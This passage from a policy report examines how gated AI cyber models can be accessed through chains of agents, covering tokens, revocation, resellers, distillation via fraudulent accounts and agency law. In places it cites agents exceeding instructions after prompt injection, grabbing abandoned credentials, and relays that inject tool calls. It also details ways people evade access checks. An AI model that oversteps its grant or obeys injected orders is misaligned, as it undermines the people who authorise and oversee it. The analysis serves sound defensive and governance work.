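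- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends, and it can include a summary of the agent's goal.

The delegation token can refer to the other tokens by their hashes, which are short values computed from their contents. A service would then detect if someone attached the team lead's grant to a different agent.

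With this design, the team lead and the engineer could each sign a grant for the shared agent, and each request would carry one of the two grants. The provider would learn more about who gave the instructions than it does from an API key. But the agent would have to decide which grant each request falls under, and the request on the sixteenth night could fall under either. If only the team lead's grant allowed the capability, the agent might simply use hers. NIST warns that agents pursuing a goal may even pick up abandoned credentials to get more access.

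South and colleagues consider plain-language permissions too ambiguous to enforce by themselves. They propose that an AI system translate an instruction such as "test the login server but stay away from patient records" into a list of machines and folders. The user would review the list, and ordinary software would enforce it. This suits a hospital network, where the machines can be listed. It is less suitable for a condition about purpose, such as "defensive use only", because a list of machines can't express it.

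### Narrowing a grant at each step

An agent that hires another agent should pass on no more authority than it has. Each grant in a chain may therefore only narrow the one before it, and the permission at the end is the intersection of all the grants. If the grants allow the sets of actions G₁, G₂ and so on up to Gₙ, the last agent may do only what is in G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ. The grants for the hospital's systems might look like this:

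| Grant | Systems | Actions | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital to the firm | Login server, patient portal, email | Find flaws, write exploits | Day 30 |
| Firm to its agent | Login server, patient portal | Find flaws, write exploits | Day 21 |
| Firm's agent to the contractor's agent | Patient portal, billing system | Find flaws | Day 17 |
| Intersection | Patient portal | Find flaws | Day 17 |

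The billing system is excluded because the firm's agent had no permission to test it and so couldn't pass that permission on. The hospital can't grant access to the gated model; that access has to come from the provider through the firm. A request for an exploit therefore needs two chains of authority, one starting with the hospital and one with the provider.

An agent can narrow a token in two main ways. It can ask the authorization server for a weaker one, which keeps control in one place but takes time, or it can use a format such as macaroons or Biscuits, which lets any holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. South considers the second approach better suited to loose networks of agents, although it makes tokens harder to cancel.

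Agents can exceed an overall limit even when each grant is narrowed correctly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent methods, gives the example of an agent that may buy one item. It hires two agents and allows each to buy one, and together they buy two. If the hospital permitted a single live attack on its login server, two subagents could break that limit in the same way. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the attack before carrying it out.

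A restriction can also be lost when one system translates it for another. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general permission to send email. The mail service then checks the credential correctly and still lets the agent write to Bob. The example token above has the same fault, because it allows the agent to write exploits but doesn't mention the hospital. The provider couldn't tell from it whether the target was the hospital's server.

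### When the next agent belongs to another company

Inside the firm, one server has records of both employees and the agent, and it can check every grant. The contractor has its own server. If the contractor's agent called the gated model directly, it would present a token from that server, which the provider may never have dealt with.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, a service in this situation typically has no prior reason to trust the other organisation's identity system, no shared definitions of the permissions in the token and no way to verify that the earlier grants were genuine. Without shared definitions, a program can't check whether permissions have been narrowed. If the firm's token allows "find-flaws" and the contractor's allows "deep-scan", no general rule determines which permission is wider.

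Companies can solve this by agreeing in advance. South describes a draft method in which one organisation's server accepts a token from another and exchanges it for one of its own, preserving the original user's identity. That would work for a contractor the firm uses every month, but it is harder when an agent finds and hires a new contractor during a job.

In the running case, the contractor's agent never calls the model. It sends its finding to the firm's agent, which makes the request with its own token. Authority passes from the firm to the contractor, but the finding travels the other way, so the token doesn't show that the contractor was involved. This is acceptable if only authority matters, since Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent decide from a source entitled to grant permission. But a provider that cares who shapes the requests would want to know about the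 contractor.

### The missing format and the US standards project

Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed token format that carries a whole delegation chain in a verifiable form. One draft they reviewed covers much of the problem, but its security section still read "TODO Security". South is more optimistic about existing standards. He thinks they work well inside one organisation while the user is present, but leave gaps when agents work alone for a long time or cross into other organisations.

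Engineers are working on the missing format. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the exchange standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain they form. It proposes six sets of rules, one of which discloses the full chain while others disclose only part of it. A contractor may have good commercial reasons to hide its suppliers, but a provider that tests eligibility would probably insist on seeing the full chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related problem that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone. Both documents are drafts, not standards.

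The US government's project is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes a demonstration with commercially available technology, leading to a practical guide. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the demonstration would cover agents in enterprise settings. These are closer to the firm's own agent than to a stranger's agent hired for an afternoon.

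The paper drew more than 600 responses. In November, the demonstration was still only planned, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a NIST talk. NCCoE is still soliciting comments and has yet to draft a project description, according to the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

### Know your agent

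Some companies want to check agents roughly as banks check customers. South describes KYAPay, a protocol whose "know your agent" check produces one token with verified identity details and payment information. An agent can use the token to sign up and pay at a service where its user has no account. Otsuka and colleagues also list commercial products from Vouched, which sells checks on agents, and HUMAN Security, which helps websites decide whether a visiting agent is authorised or malicious. Products in this market use incompatible credential formats, so an agent that passes one company's check may have to be checked again elsewhere.

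Such a check is an improvement where anyone can register an agent anonymously. South criticises an early registration method for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, because it created clients with no link to a real developer or company.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a more thorough check that ties an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, its measured behaviour, its cryptographic keys and a time-limited grant from a human. If someone secretly swapped the model, the agent's behaviour should no longer match the record.

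This could help the provider confirm that it is dealing with the same agent as last week, but it wouldn't make the engineer eligible. Identifying an agent also doesn't predict its next action. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a correctly authenticated agent can go beyond its instructions a moment later, for instance after a prompt injection.

### Proving citizenship without showing a passport

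A provider could use verifiable credentials to learn the nationality of everyone who instructs an agent, which would be less intrusive than collecting their passports. An issuer, such as a passport office, signs a set of facts about a person. The person keeps the signed facts in a digital wallet and can show one without revealing the rest. With a zero-knowledge proof, the person can prove a statement about those facts without revealing any of them.

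Under the June order, the engineer would have needed to prove something like "I am a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum." If he had a green card, he could prove this without revealing to the provider which part applied to him or that he was French. The agent could attach the proof to requests that follow his instructions.

This depends on an authority issuing suitable credentials. EU law requires digital identity wallets. The EU designed them for citizens, but Otsuka and colleagues think their cryptography could extend to agents. Governments already certify citizenship, but no office certifies that an American firm is free of foreign control, so the same technique would do little for an ownership rule.

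A more serious difficulty is that the team lead could create a proof and let the engineer's requests use it. Some zero-knowledge systems also stop a service from linking one use of a credential to another, which protects honest users but could hide that one American was vouching for a hundred strangers. A pseudonym that stayed the same at each provider would make this easier to notice but would give users somewhat less privacy. South sees a deep tension here, because the records that make an agent's actions traceable also make it possible to profile its user.

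### When the facts change during the run

Suppose the engineer gives his instruction on the ninth day and leaves the firm on the eleventh. On the thirteenth, the company from the barred country buys out the founders. On the fifteenth, the provider's approval lapses because nobody renewed it. On the night of the sixteenth, the agent asks for the exploit.

The agent's token may keep working after any of these events. Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the new token to the old ones. Cancelling the original token ends the new one only if the system's engineers designed it to. A server can also issue a refresh token, which lets the agent keep getting new tokens after the user's credential has expired.

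Different people know about each event. The provider knows when its own approval lapses, and the firm's personnel department knows that the engineer has left. The owners and their lawyers may be the only ones who know about the sale until someone reports it. None of the methods compared below can respond to an event until someone has entered it into a system.

The simplest protection is a short expiry time. If a token lasts an hour, the agent can misuse it for at most an hour, provided someone checks the facts before issuing the next one. Automatic renewal without a check offers almost no protection against these three events. Short lifetimes also increase traffic to the authorization server, and the agent may have to stop if that server fails.

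An agent that sends one request a second could make 3,600 requests in an hour. South suggests limiting the number of operations, so a token might cover 20 requests for exploits however fast the agent works. The agent would then need new tokens more often during busy periods, even when its work is legitimate.

Revocation means cancelling a grant before it expires. This is fairly easy if the provider checks every token with one central server, but that delays each request. It is much harder if agents have made narrower copies of a token offline, and South calls revocation largely unsolved for chains of such copies. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security alerts between organisations in near real time. To use it in the running case, the firm, the platform, the contractor and the provider would all have to support it.

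Revoking an agent's credential also doesn't take back what the agent has already received. Zhou and Zhang note that cancelling the credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already sent. If the exploit arrived at 2:59 and the firm revokes the token at 3:00, the agent still has the exploit, so the firm has to control the file itself.

It isn't obvious what the firm should revoke when the engineer leaves. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that lets others keep access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. Under a similar rule, the firm's agent could continue because the team lead had authorised it too. The hospital would probably prefer that to an abandoned test. But the engineer's instruction would still be in the agent's memory, and the agent would carry it out on the team lead's authority alone. The firm would therefore have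 to review his unfinished instructions as well as close his account.

A service can recheck the facts behind a grant of authority at important moments instead of waiting for someone to revoke it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment system that checks current authority whenever someone relies on it, for example when a session renews, a payment starts or a source of information changes. Riskier payments can require a live check instead of a recent stored answer. The paper comes from ChainIT and describes the company's own product, so it is better evidence that such a system is possible than that it works well.

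Each repeated check needs an up-to-date source. The provider can easily look up its own approval. The firm could connect its personnel system to its authorization server, so that the engineer's departure triggers a check. The provider has no federal register of the firm's owners to consult, so it would have to rely on the new owners to report the sale.

The provider could also require fresh human approval for sensitive steps. Under the Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard, the agent's request sends a prompt to a person's phone, and the agent can do other work while it waits. On the sixteenth night the team lead is asleep, so the exploit would have to wait until morning. That delay is minor in a three-week test, but serious if the hospital is under attack and needs help immediately.

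The prompt should describe the exact request. In ChainIT's design, approval covers a hash of all the payment details, so changing the recipient or the amount makes the approval invalid. For an exploit, the details could include the target and the recipient of the result. The agent would then be unable to use approval for an attack on the login server to attack another machine.

If prompts come too often, people stop reading them. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "allow", but it gives no figures for how often people approve agents' requests carelessly. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that CIBA can keep up with autonomous agents. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related actions and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold.

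The firm could sensibly let routine analysis run on short-lived tokens and ask the team lead about each new exploit target, while the provider checks its own approval at every renewal. These checks would catch the lapsed approval automatically and give the team lead a chance to stop the engineer's old instruction, but they would probably miss the sale.

### What a valid chain leaves open

Even a complete and up-to-date chain proves only that each party granted authority to the next, not that the first party is eligible. In the example token, "team-lead" is a name that the firm's server has vouched for. The token doesn't record the team lead's citizenship or who owns the firm. If the firm added a "US person" field, it would be only as reliable as the firm's own check.

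The first person named in the chain may also not be the real beneficiary. If the team lead had secretly taken the job for a client in the barred country, she could sign the delegation with her own key, the agent could narrow every grant correctly, and the provider would find every signature valid. The chain would have no record of the client, who gave the instruction in person before the first token was issued.

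## Intermediaries who pass access on

The team lead is acting as an intermediary, a party that obtains access and passes it on. Her secret client never has to apply to the provider, because her access is enough for both of them. Many intermediaries are ordinary businesses that providers know about and encourage, but others exist to serve people the provider has refused.

| Intermediary | What the provider sees | What it may not see |
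|---|---|---|
| Open platform, such as a coding tool built on a model | The platform and its requests | Which customer is behind a request, and why |
| Authorised reseller, such as a cloud company | A partner with a contract | The partner's customers, unless the contract makes the partner name them |
| Unauthorised reseller | One ordinary-looking account, or thousands of them | That anyone is reselling access, and to whom |
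| Overseas subsidiary | A company in a supported country | How much of the work reaches its parent |
| Person who lends an identity | A real person with genuine documents | Who uses the account afterwards |

An open platform and an unauthorised reseller can work in much the same way, since both forward other people's requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by what they disclose. A documented channel publishes its route to the model, belongs to a company anyone can look up and serves only authorised regions. A "shadow API" hides its route, sells access under its own credentials and gets around regional restrictions.

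An intermediary that is open about its own business may still not reveal who its customers are. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, lists cloud companies and aggregators among the routes that Chinese AI companies used to reach American models. An aggregator offers many companies' models through one account, and the agencies wrote that the aggregators used in these campaigns automatically obscure information about their users. A legitimate platform can similarly obscure who its customers are just by sending all their requests from its own account.

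### Copying through fraudulent accounts

The largest documented cases involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

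According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made it harder to notice.

Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, described a later and larger case. Anthropic told two US senators in a letter about 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. It blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to Reuters. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send, so anyone looking at a single account would have had little reason for suspicion.

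Anthropic made these attributions itself, and they support the export controls it favours. It gave some evidence for the attributions. For example, data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory names the same four companies and adds StepFun and Z.AI. That makes the attributions more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' records.

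The accounts in these cases gave access to Claude models on general sale, so the cases mostly show people getting around a location rule. They are weaker evidence about gated models, where a fraudster also has to invent a plausible security business. But Anthropic named security research programmes, along with educational accounts and start-up schemes, as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It says it has since tightened the checks on all three.

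### How large the resale market is

Chinese users call the unauthorised resellers' servers "transfer stations". A reseller pools many accounts with a provider and gives each customer its own key, so the provider sees only the server. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 such servers in eight days of scanning data, and that its total later passed 80,000. The servers were spread over hundreds of networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of the first 10,867.

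This is a count of servers, and one reseller may run many. Team Cymru also found 17 servers that sent traffic directly to Anthropic, sending 58 times as much data as they received. The firm thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the requests. Coding agents would produce a similar imbalance, because they often send a long history of their work with each request and get a short answer.

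The sellers do little to hide from their customers. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other American models. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes resellers advertising openly and taking payment in yuan.

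US officials have mostly treated resellers as a tool of Chinese AI companies. A White House memo of April 2026, quoted by ASIS International, warned of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" used for coordinated copying. Qian (2026), a researcher on Chinese technology policy, thinks this misreads the market. Resellers' customers include professors, students and hobbyists, who may pay as little as 10% of the official price. Some businesses supply accounts, some run the servers and others resell to the public, but few do all three. When a provider bans an account, these businesses can replace it within hours.

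Qian relied partly on informal conversations, so her account is better evidence of how the market works than of its size. If she is right, most of these resellers' customers want cheap coding help and have no interest in copying Claude. A provider still can't tell them apart from someone who wants an exploit, because they all use the same accounts.

### What a reseller can hide from its customers

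A reseller can deceive its customers too. It can read and change each request and answer. Some Chinese developers told Qian that resellers make their real profit by selling records of these exchanges, but she could not verify this. Someone who bought an exploit through a reseller would have to assume that the reseller had kept a copy.

Customers may not get the model they asked for either. Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who did not make their identity clear ran 15 of these APIs. The researchers tested three of the services in depth, using 24 combinations of service and model. In 11 of the 24, the answers failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's characteristic answers with those of known models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical questions through the official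 service, but about 37% through the shadow services. The fingerprint test is probabilistic, so a failure suggests but does not prove that the service substituted another model.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested ten cheap relays and ten that charged the official price or more. The answers differed from the official model's at seven of the cheap relays and two of the others, though this gap could be due to chance. The sample left out services that required cryptocurrency or had no English interface, so it is probably weak evidence about the Chinese market.

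A model acts through tool calls, which tell the agent's software to do something such as run a command. In the first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls even though the researchers had disabled tool calling. The researchers did not run these calls, and they saw none in the second round, 11 to 18 days later. They also confirmed no harmful additions in 3,332 answers about code and software setup. The evidence for deliberate tampering is therefore weak, but it does show that an agent's own software should enforce its permissions, because an intermediary between the agent and the model may be able to give the agent orders.

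### Subsidiaries and borrowed identities

An overseas subsidiary can open an account in its own name in a supported country, use the model itself and send the results to its parent, all without disguising anything. Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September 2025 because, it said, companies from barred places continued to reach Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, though it did not say how many. Anthropic can apply the rule to a subsidiary only if it can find out who owns the subsidiary.

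People who lend their identity are harder to detect during the check. Qian reports that recruiters travel to poorer countries and find people willing to complete identity checks for others. The document is genuine and the face matches it, so the check correctly verifies a person who will never use the account. The lender risks having a criminal reuse the same face and documents to open a bank account. Lending an identity defeats individual approval more easily than company approval, because a company must also show a business, a website and a record of security work.

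### OpenAI's ban on passing access on

OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from "resale, proxying, embedding, or downstream access" for outsiders. Proxying means forwarding other people's requests through one's own access, and embedding means building the model into a product. Approved companies may use the models only for internal work, and OpenAI refers anyone with external customers to a separate Daybreak Partner Program.

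OpenAI accepts an intermediary that it has chosen itself. Customers can reach its cyber models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers many companies' models, but they must still apply to OpenAI and get its approval. In its government tier, OpenAI similarly lets contractors use the models, but only in support of the approved government work.

In the running case, the coding platform therefore can't get approval for itself and then offer the gated model to the firm. The firm would need OpenAI's written consent to share its own key with the platform, because the platform is a third party. The firm should either ask for that consent or run the agent on its own machines. Moving the agent would leave one fewer company between OpenAI and the people giving instructions.

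### Anthropic's enrolment link

Anthropic lets customers of some third-party platforms join its Cyber Verification Program through the platform:

1. The customer asks the platform for an enrolment link.
2. The customer opens it, signs in with an Anthropic account and links its profile on the platform to that account.
3. The customer applies to Anthropic, which makes the decision.
4. After approval, the customer turns on access for the linked profile.

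The platform has to support the programme, and the highest tier isn't available this way. Cursor, a coding platform, offered an early version in June 2026, before Anthropic introduced its three tiers. In documentation republished by Tech Dev Notes, Cursor said that it passed on the application but any agreement was solely between the customer and Anthropic. It checked the customer's approval every two hours and gave access only to members of a group the customer had set up. Cursor could not apply its usual promise of zero data retention to these requests.

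In the running case, such a link lets Anthropic match a request from the platform's servers to a firm it has approved, and cut off that firm without blocking the platform's other customers. The link doesn't identify the French engineer behind a particular instruction, so the firm still has to put him in the right group and keep people outside that group from instructing the agent.

Anthropic treats the firm's work for the hospital as a managed service, which the firm must register in a separate application naming a company officer who signs off. The firm's own staff must run the model, and the hospital may receive only finished work such as a report or repaired code. If the hospital's technicians could instruct the agent or read its answers as written, the firm would be offering what Anthropic calls an unconstrained product, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for those.

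### The contractor's agent

Neither policy gives much guidance on an outside agent that only contributes information. On the sixteenth night, the contractor's agent sent a finding to the firm's agent and received nothing from the gated model, so the firm probably did not pass on any access.

Suppose the contractor's agent finds a flaw and asks the firm's agent for an exploit to confirm it. The firm's agent asks the gated model and sends back the answer. The contractor has used the model without an account, with the firm's agent as a proxy. The firm would probably breach OpenAI's ban on sharing the model's capabilities, or Anthropic's requirement that the firm's own staff do the work, even though nobody at the firm decided to share anything.

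The contractor could apply for its own approval, but Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days, and the agents may need an answer in minutes. It is more practical for the firm to stop its agent from sending exploits to anyone outside the firm. That restriction has to be in the agent's software, because the provider sees a normal request from an approved customer and can't tell where the output goes.

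The ban is easier to state and requires little of OpenAI, but it produces no information about anyone who breaks it. Anthropic learns about another layer of customers through enrolment, as long as they come forward and their platform cooperates. Enrolment also makes honest use easier on platforms many companies already depend on. The team lead's secret client would get past both policies, because neither provider has any reason to ask about a client the firm hasn't declared.

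### How one bank serves another bank's customers

Banks have dealt with the same problem for much longer. A small bank in Honduras may have no branch in New York, but its customers still need to send dollars there. It opens an account with an American bank, which makes the payments for it. In this arrangement, called correspondent banking, the American bank is the correspondent and the Honduran bank is the respondent. When a coffee exporter in Honduras pays a supplier in Texas, the correspondent moves the money without having met the exporter.

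The respondent can also let other banks use the account. A rural bank that sends its customers' payments through the Honduran bank has a nested relationship with the correspondent. The American bank may be moving money for a customer two banks away and may not know that the rural bank exists.

FATF's Recommendation 13 sets out what a correspondent must do before it opens a cross-border account for another bank:

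- Learn what business the respondent does, what reputation it has and how well its authorities supervise it.
- Assess the respondent's controls against money laundering.
- Get approval from its own senior management.
- Establish which bank is responsible for which checks.

The correspondent bank must also refuse to deal with shell banks, which have no physical presence and belong to no supervised group. It must satisfy itself that the respondent doesn't let shell banks use the account.

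The correspondent doesn't normally have to check the respondent's customers itself. FATF confirmed this in 2016 guidance, after banks began to fear they had to know their customers' customers. The main exception is a payable-through account, which the respondent's customers can use directly, for instance by writing cheques on it. The correspondent must then be satisfied that the respondent has checked those customers and can supply the information on request.

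American rules go further for some higher-risk foreign banks, such as those with an offshore licence. A US bank must find out whether such a respondent serves other foreign banks through the account and take reasonable steps to assess the risk, which can include learning those banks' names. If the respondent's shares are not publicly traded, the US bank must also identify anyone who holds 10% or more of its voting shares, compared with 25% for ordinary companies.

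These distinctions fit AI platforms quite well. A managed service resembles an ordinary correspondent account, because the hospital gets the result but never directs the model. A platform on which customers write their own prompts resembles a payable-through account. Under the bank rule, the provider could rely on the platform's checks if it could get the details on request. Anthropic's enrolment link is stricter, because Anthropic itself checks the customer. The contractor's agent would be the nested user if it obtained exploits through the firm's agent.

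The arrangement depends on the first bank assessing the second. US prosecutors found in 2012 that HSBC's American bank had done no due diligence on its sister banks, including the one in Mexico. At least $881 million in drug money passed through the American bank, and the HSBC group paid about $1.9 billion to settle the case. The American bank had relied on the shared name instead of checking, and a provider could make the same mistake with a well-known platform.

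### The withdrawal from whole regions

Large penalties gave banks a reason to drop respondents that earned them little and might expose them to such penalties. Many did so, often without examining each respondent, a practice that became known as de-risking. In 2014 FATF objected to banks cutting off entire classes of customers without assessing them individually.

Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. The decline was greater in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. This suggests that banks did respond to risk, but more to the risk of a country than to that of a customer. Low profits and the cost of compliance also contributed, so the penalties don't explain the whole decline.

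Many of the people who lost access had done nothing wrong. In February 2015, Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of companies that sent money from Somalis in the United States to their relatives. The families still needed the money, and some senders could turn to cash or informal channels, where the authorities see less.

AI providers may also be tempted to refuse everyone in a region. When Anthropic decides who may join its cyber programme, it considers the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to share access. Those concerns are reasonable, but a careful hospital security firm can't change its country's laws. If a provider refused the whole region, some organisations would go without access, and others might buy it from an unauthorised reseller. Qian argues that access controls rarely stop determined users and create profits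 for those who help them get around the controls. This applies less to a gated cyber model, because few accounts have access and a reseller risks losing a scarce account with each customer it adds.

### The cloud proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar duties for companies that rent out computing power, such as Amazon and Microsoft. It was worried that foreign hackers were renting American servers, often through resellers, and abandoning them before investigators could trace them. The proposal had four main parts:

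- Each cloud company would have a written programme for finding out which customers were foreign and verifying their identity. It would collect details such as names, addresses, means of payment and the network addresses they used.
- If a foreign customer was a company, the cloud company would also identify its beneficial owners, meaning individuals with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership.
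- The cloud company would make sure that its foreign resellers ran such programmes too, and would stop dealing with resellers that didn't comply.
- It would report to Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The Commerce Department would also have been able to restrict accounts for particular foreign customers or countries. Under the reseller provision, the American company would supervise the reseller's checks without repeating them, much as a correspondent bank relies on a respondent's checks. But foreign customers could avoid the paperwork by renting from a non-American company, and the United States would then know even less about what they did.

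The proposal appears never to have become a binding rule. Commerce took comments until April 29, 2024, but had not issued a final rule by the change of administration in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the reseller checks and the reports on AI training. He left in place his own January 2021 order, which had called for the identity checks, so Commerce could still revive that part of the proposal. The department's chip rule of November 2026 instead deals with rented computing by requiring licences.

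Even if it had been in force, the rule would have done little about gated models. It covered services on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who sends prompts to a hosted model uses software the provider chose. In the running case, it might have covered the platform's servers, but the Delaware firm would not have counted as foreign. The contractor would have faced a check if it rented its servers from an American cloud company. If it rented them through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have done the check, and the American company might never have learned the contractor's name.

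## Who answers for what the agent does

The person or firm that qualifies for access to a gated model need not be the one that answers for its use. If the exploit knocks out the hospital's login server, the hospital will care about whom it can sue and whether they can pay, not whether the French engineer had a green card. A nationality rule might exclude the engineer, yet he could still be liable for a careless instruction. The Delaware firm might pass every check and still have to pay for harm that none of its staff intended.

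Lawyers often start with the law of agency, because it has long dealt with people who act for others.

### Legal agents and their authority

A legal agent is a person or company that acts for a principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the standard US definition, in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The team lead is the firm's legal agent when she signs a contract with the hospital on the firm's behalf.

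An employee's actual authority covers what the firm has told her to do and what she reasonably believes it wants, because nobody can spell out every step. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m. and pays $150 for a courier when others charge $75 or $100. She probably had implied authority to do so. They explain that agents who overspend without authority have to pay the difference themselves.

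Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls it ostensible authority and explains that it arises when the principal's words or conduct suggest that the agent has authority and the outsider relies on this. Suppose the firm introduces the team lead to the hospital as its head of sales but has privately told her not to sign anything worth more than $50,000. If she signs an $80,000 contract, the hospital can probably hold the firm to it.

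A legal agent who has permission can appoint a subagent for part of the work, and then answers to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the contractor were a subagent, the firm would answer to the hospital for the contractor's mistakes. Many suppliers are not legal agents because the customer doesn't control how they work, so their responsibility depends more on the contract.

Suppose the firm opens its account for a client in the barred country but tells the provider it is acting only for itself. The client is an undisclosed principal, because the provider doesn't know it exists. Desai and Riedl explain that the firm is then a party to the contract, because the provider could judge only the firm's ability to perform it. US law generally also lets the provider cancel if the firm lied about having a client it knew the provider would have refused. These rules give the provider someone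 to hold responsible, but they don't make the client eligible.

### Why software is a poor fit

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents. Software cannot consent to act for anyone. Thomson Geer, an Australian law firm, says an AI agent cannot owe duties, make contracts or be sued in its own name. Agency law also relies on people's desire to keep their jobs and avoid paying damages, which a program lacks.

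A human agent who exceeds their authority can become personally liable, so the victim still has someone to sue. If courts treated software like a human agent, a firm could say that its AI agent had exceeded its authority, and the victim would have nobody to sue. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful where AI's speed and autonomy cause the most trouble. This objection is stronger for contracts than for accidents, because employers often have to pay for harm that staff cause in the course of their work, even when the staff were disobeying instructions.

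Courts can avoid the problem by treating the AI agent as a tool and its actions as those of the person using it. But several parties have usually shaped the tool, and Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law cannot adequately deal with some of them. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that her "shadow principals" are the developers who design and market AI agents and retain hidden influence over them. In the running case, the provider trained the model and the coding platform set some of the agent's standing instructions, so both may have influenced the request on the sixteenth night. Lee would adapt existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to account for developers.

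Desai and Riedl would rather treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They point out that a program can be made to report what it learns, with little room to disobey, whereas a human employee can keep quiet. An online service can also refuse any request that it wasn't built to accept. This safeguard helps when an agent is buying a book, but it is less reassuring when the agent's job is to find ways past such refusals.

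### A chatbot ruling and a California statute

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from 2024. The airline's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but the airline refused to pay it. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded the passenger about C$800.

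The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. It relied on the law of careless statements, not on agency law. The ruling is therefore weak authority for a case about an agent that breaks into a server, but a court would probably not accept an excuse from the security firm that the tribunal refused from an airline.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that apparent authority already binds businesses to their chatbots' promises, and that this doesn't require recognising AI as a legal person. Critics reply that binding businesses in this way would slow the adoption of new technology. A pending lawsuit may test the limits of the idea. The plaintiff wants to hold OpenAI to a contract that ChatGPT tried to sign, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*.

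Since January 1, 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they can still dispute causation and foreseeability or show that someone else was at fault. The hospital could sue the provider as developer, the firm as user and perhaps the platform as modifier, and those defendants could argue about how much each should pay. Because the statute only removes a defence, the hospital would still have to prove its case, for instance by showing that the firm was careless.

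### OpenAI's indemnity clause

A contract can settle who is responsible without anyone investigating who was careless. OpenAI holds its cyber customers responsible for everything done under their credentials and also requires an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses.

Suppose the hospital sues OpenAI and wins $5 million. If the agent used the firm's credentials in a way that broke the cyber terms, the firm must reimburse OpenAI for the damages and reasonable legal fees, without the usual limits on its liability. The only exception is for government bodies that can't legally agree to such a clause. If the agent stayed within the terms and the server crashed during an authorised test, this indemnity would not apply.

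The clause allocates the cost between OpenAI and the firm. It doesn't stop the hospital from suing OpenAI, because the hospital never signed it. It also doesn't help OpenAI much if the firm has only $200,000 in the bank. The firm still has to work out whether the team lead, the engineer or the contractor caused the problem.

### Penalties with and without fault

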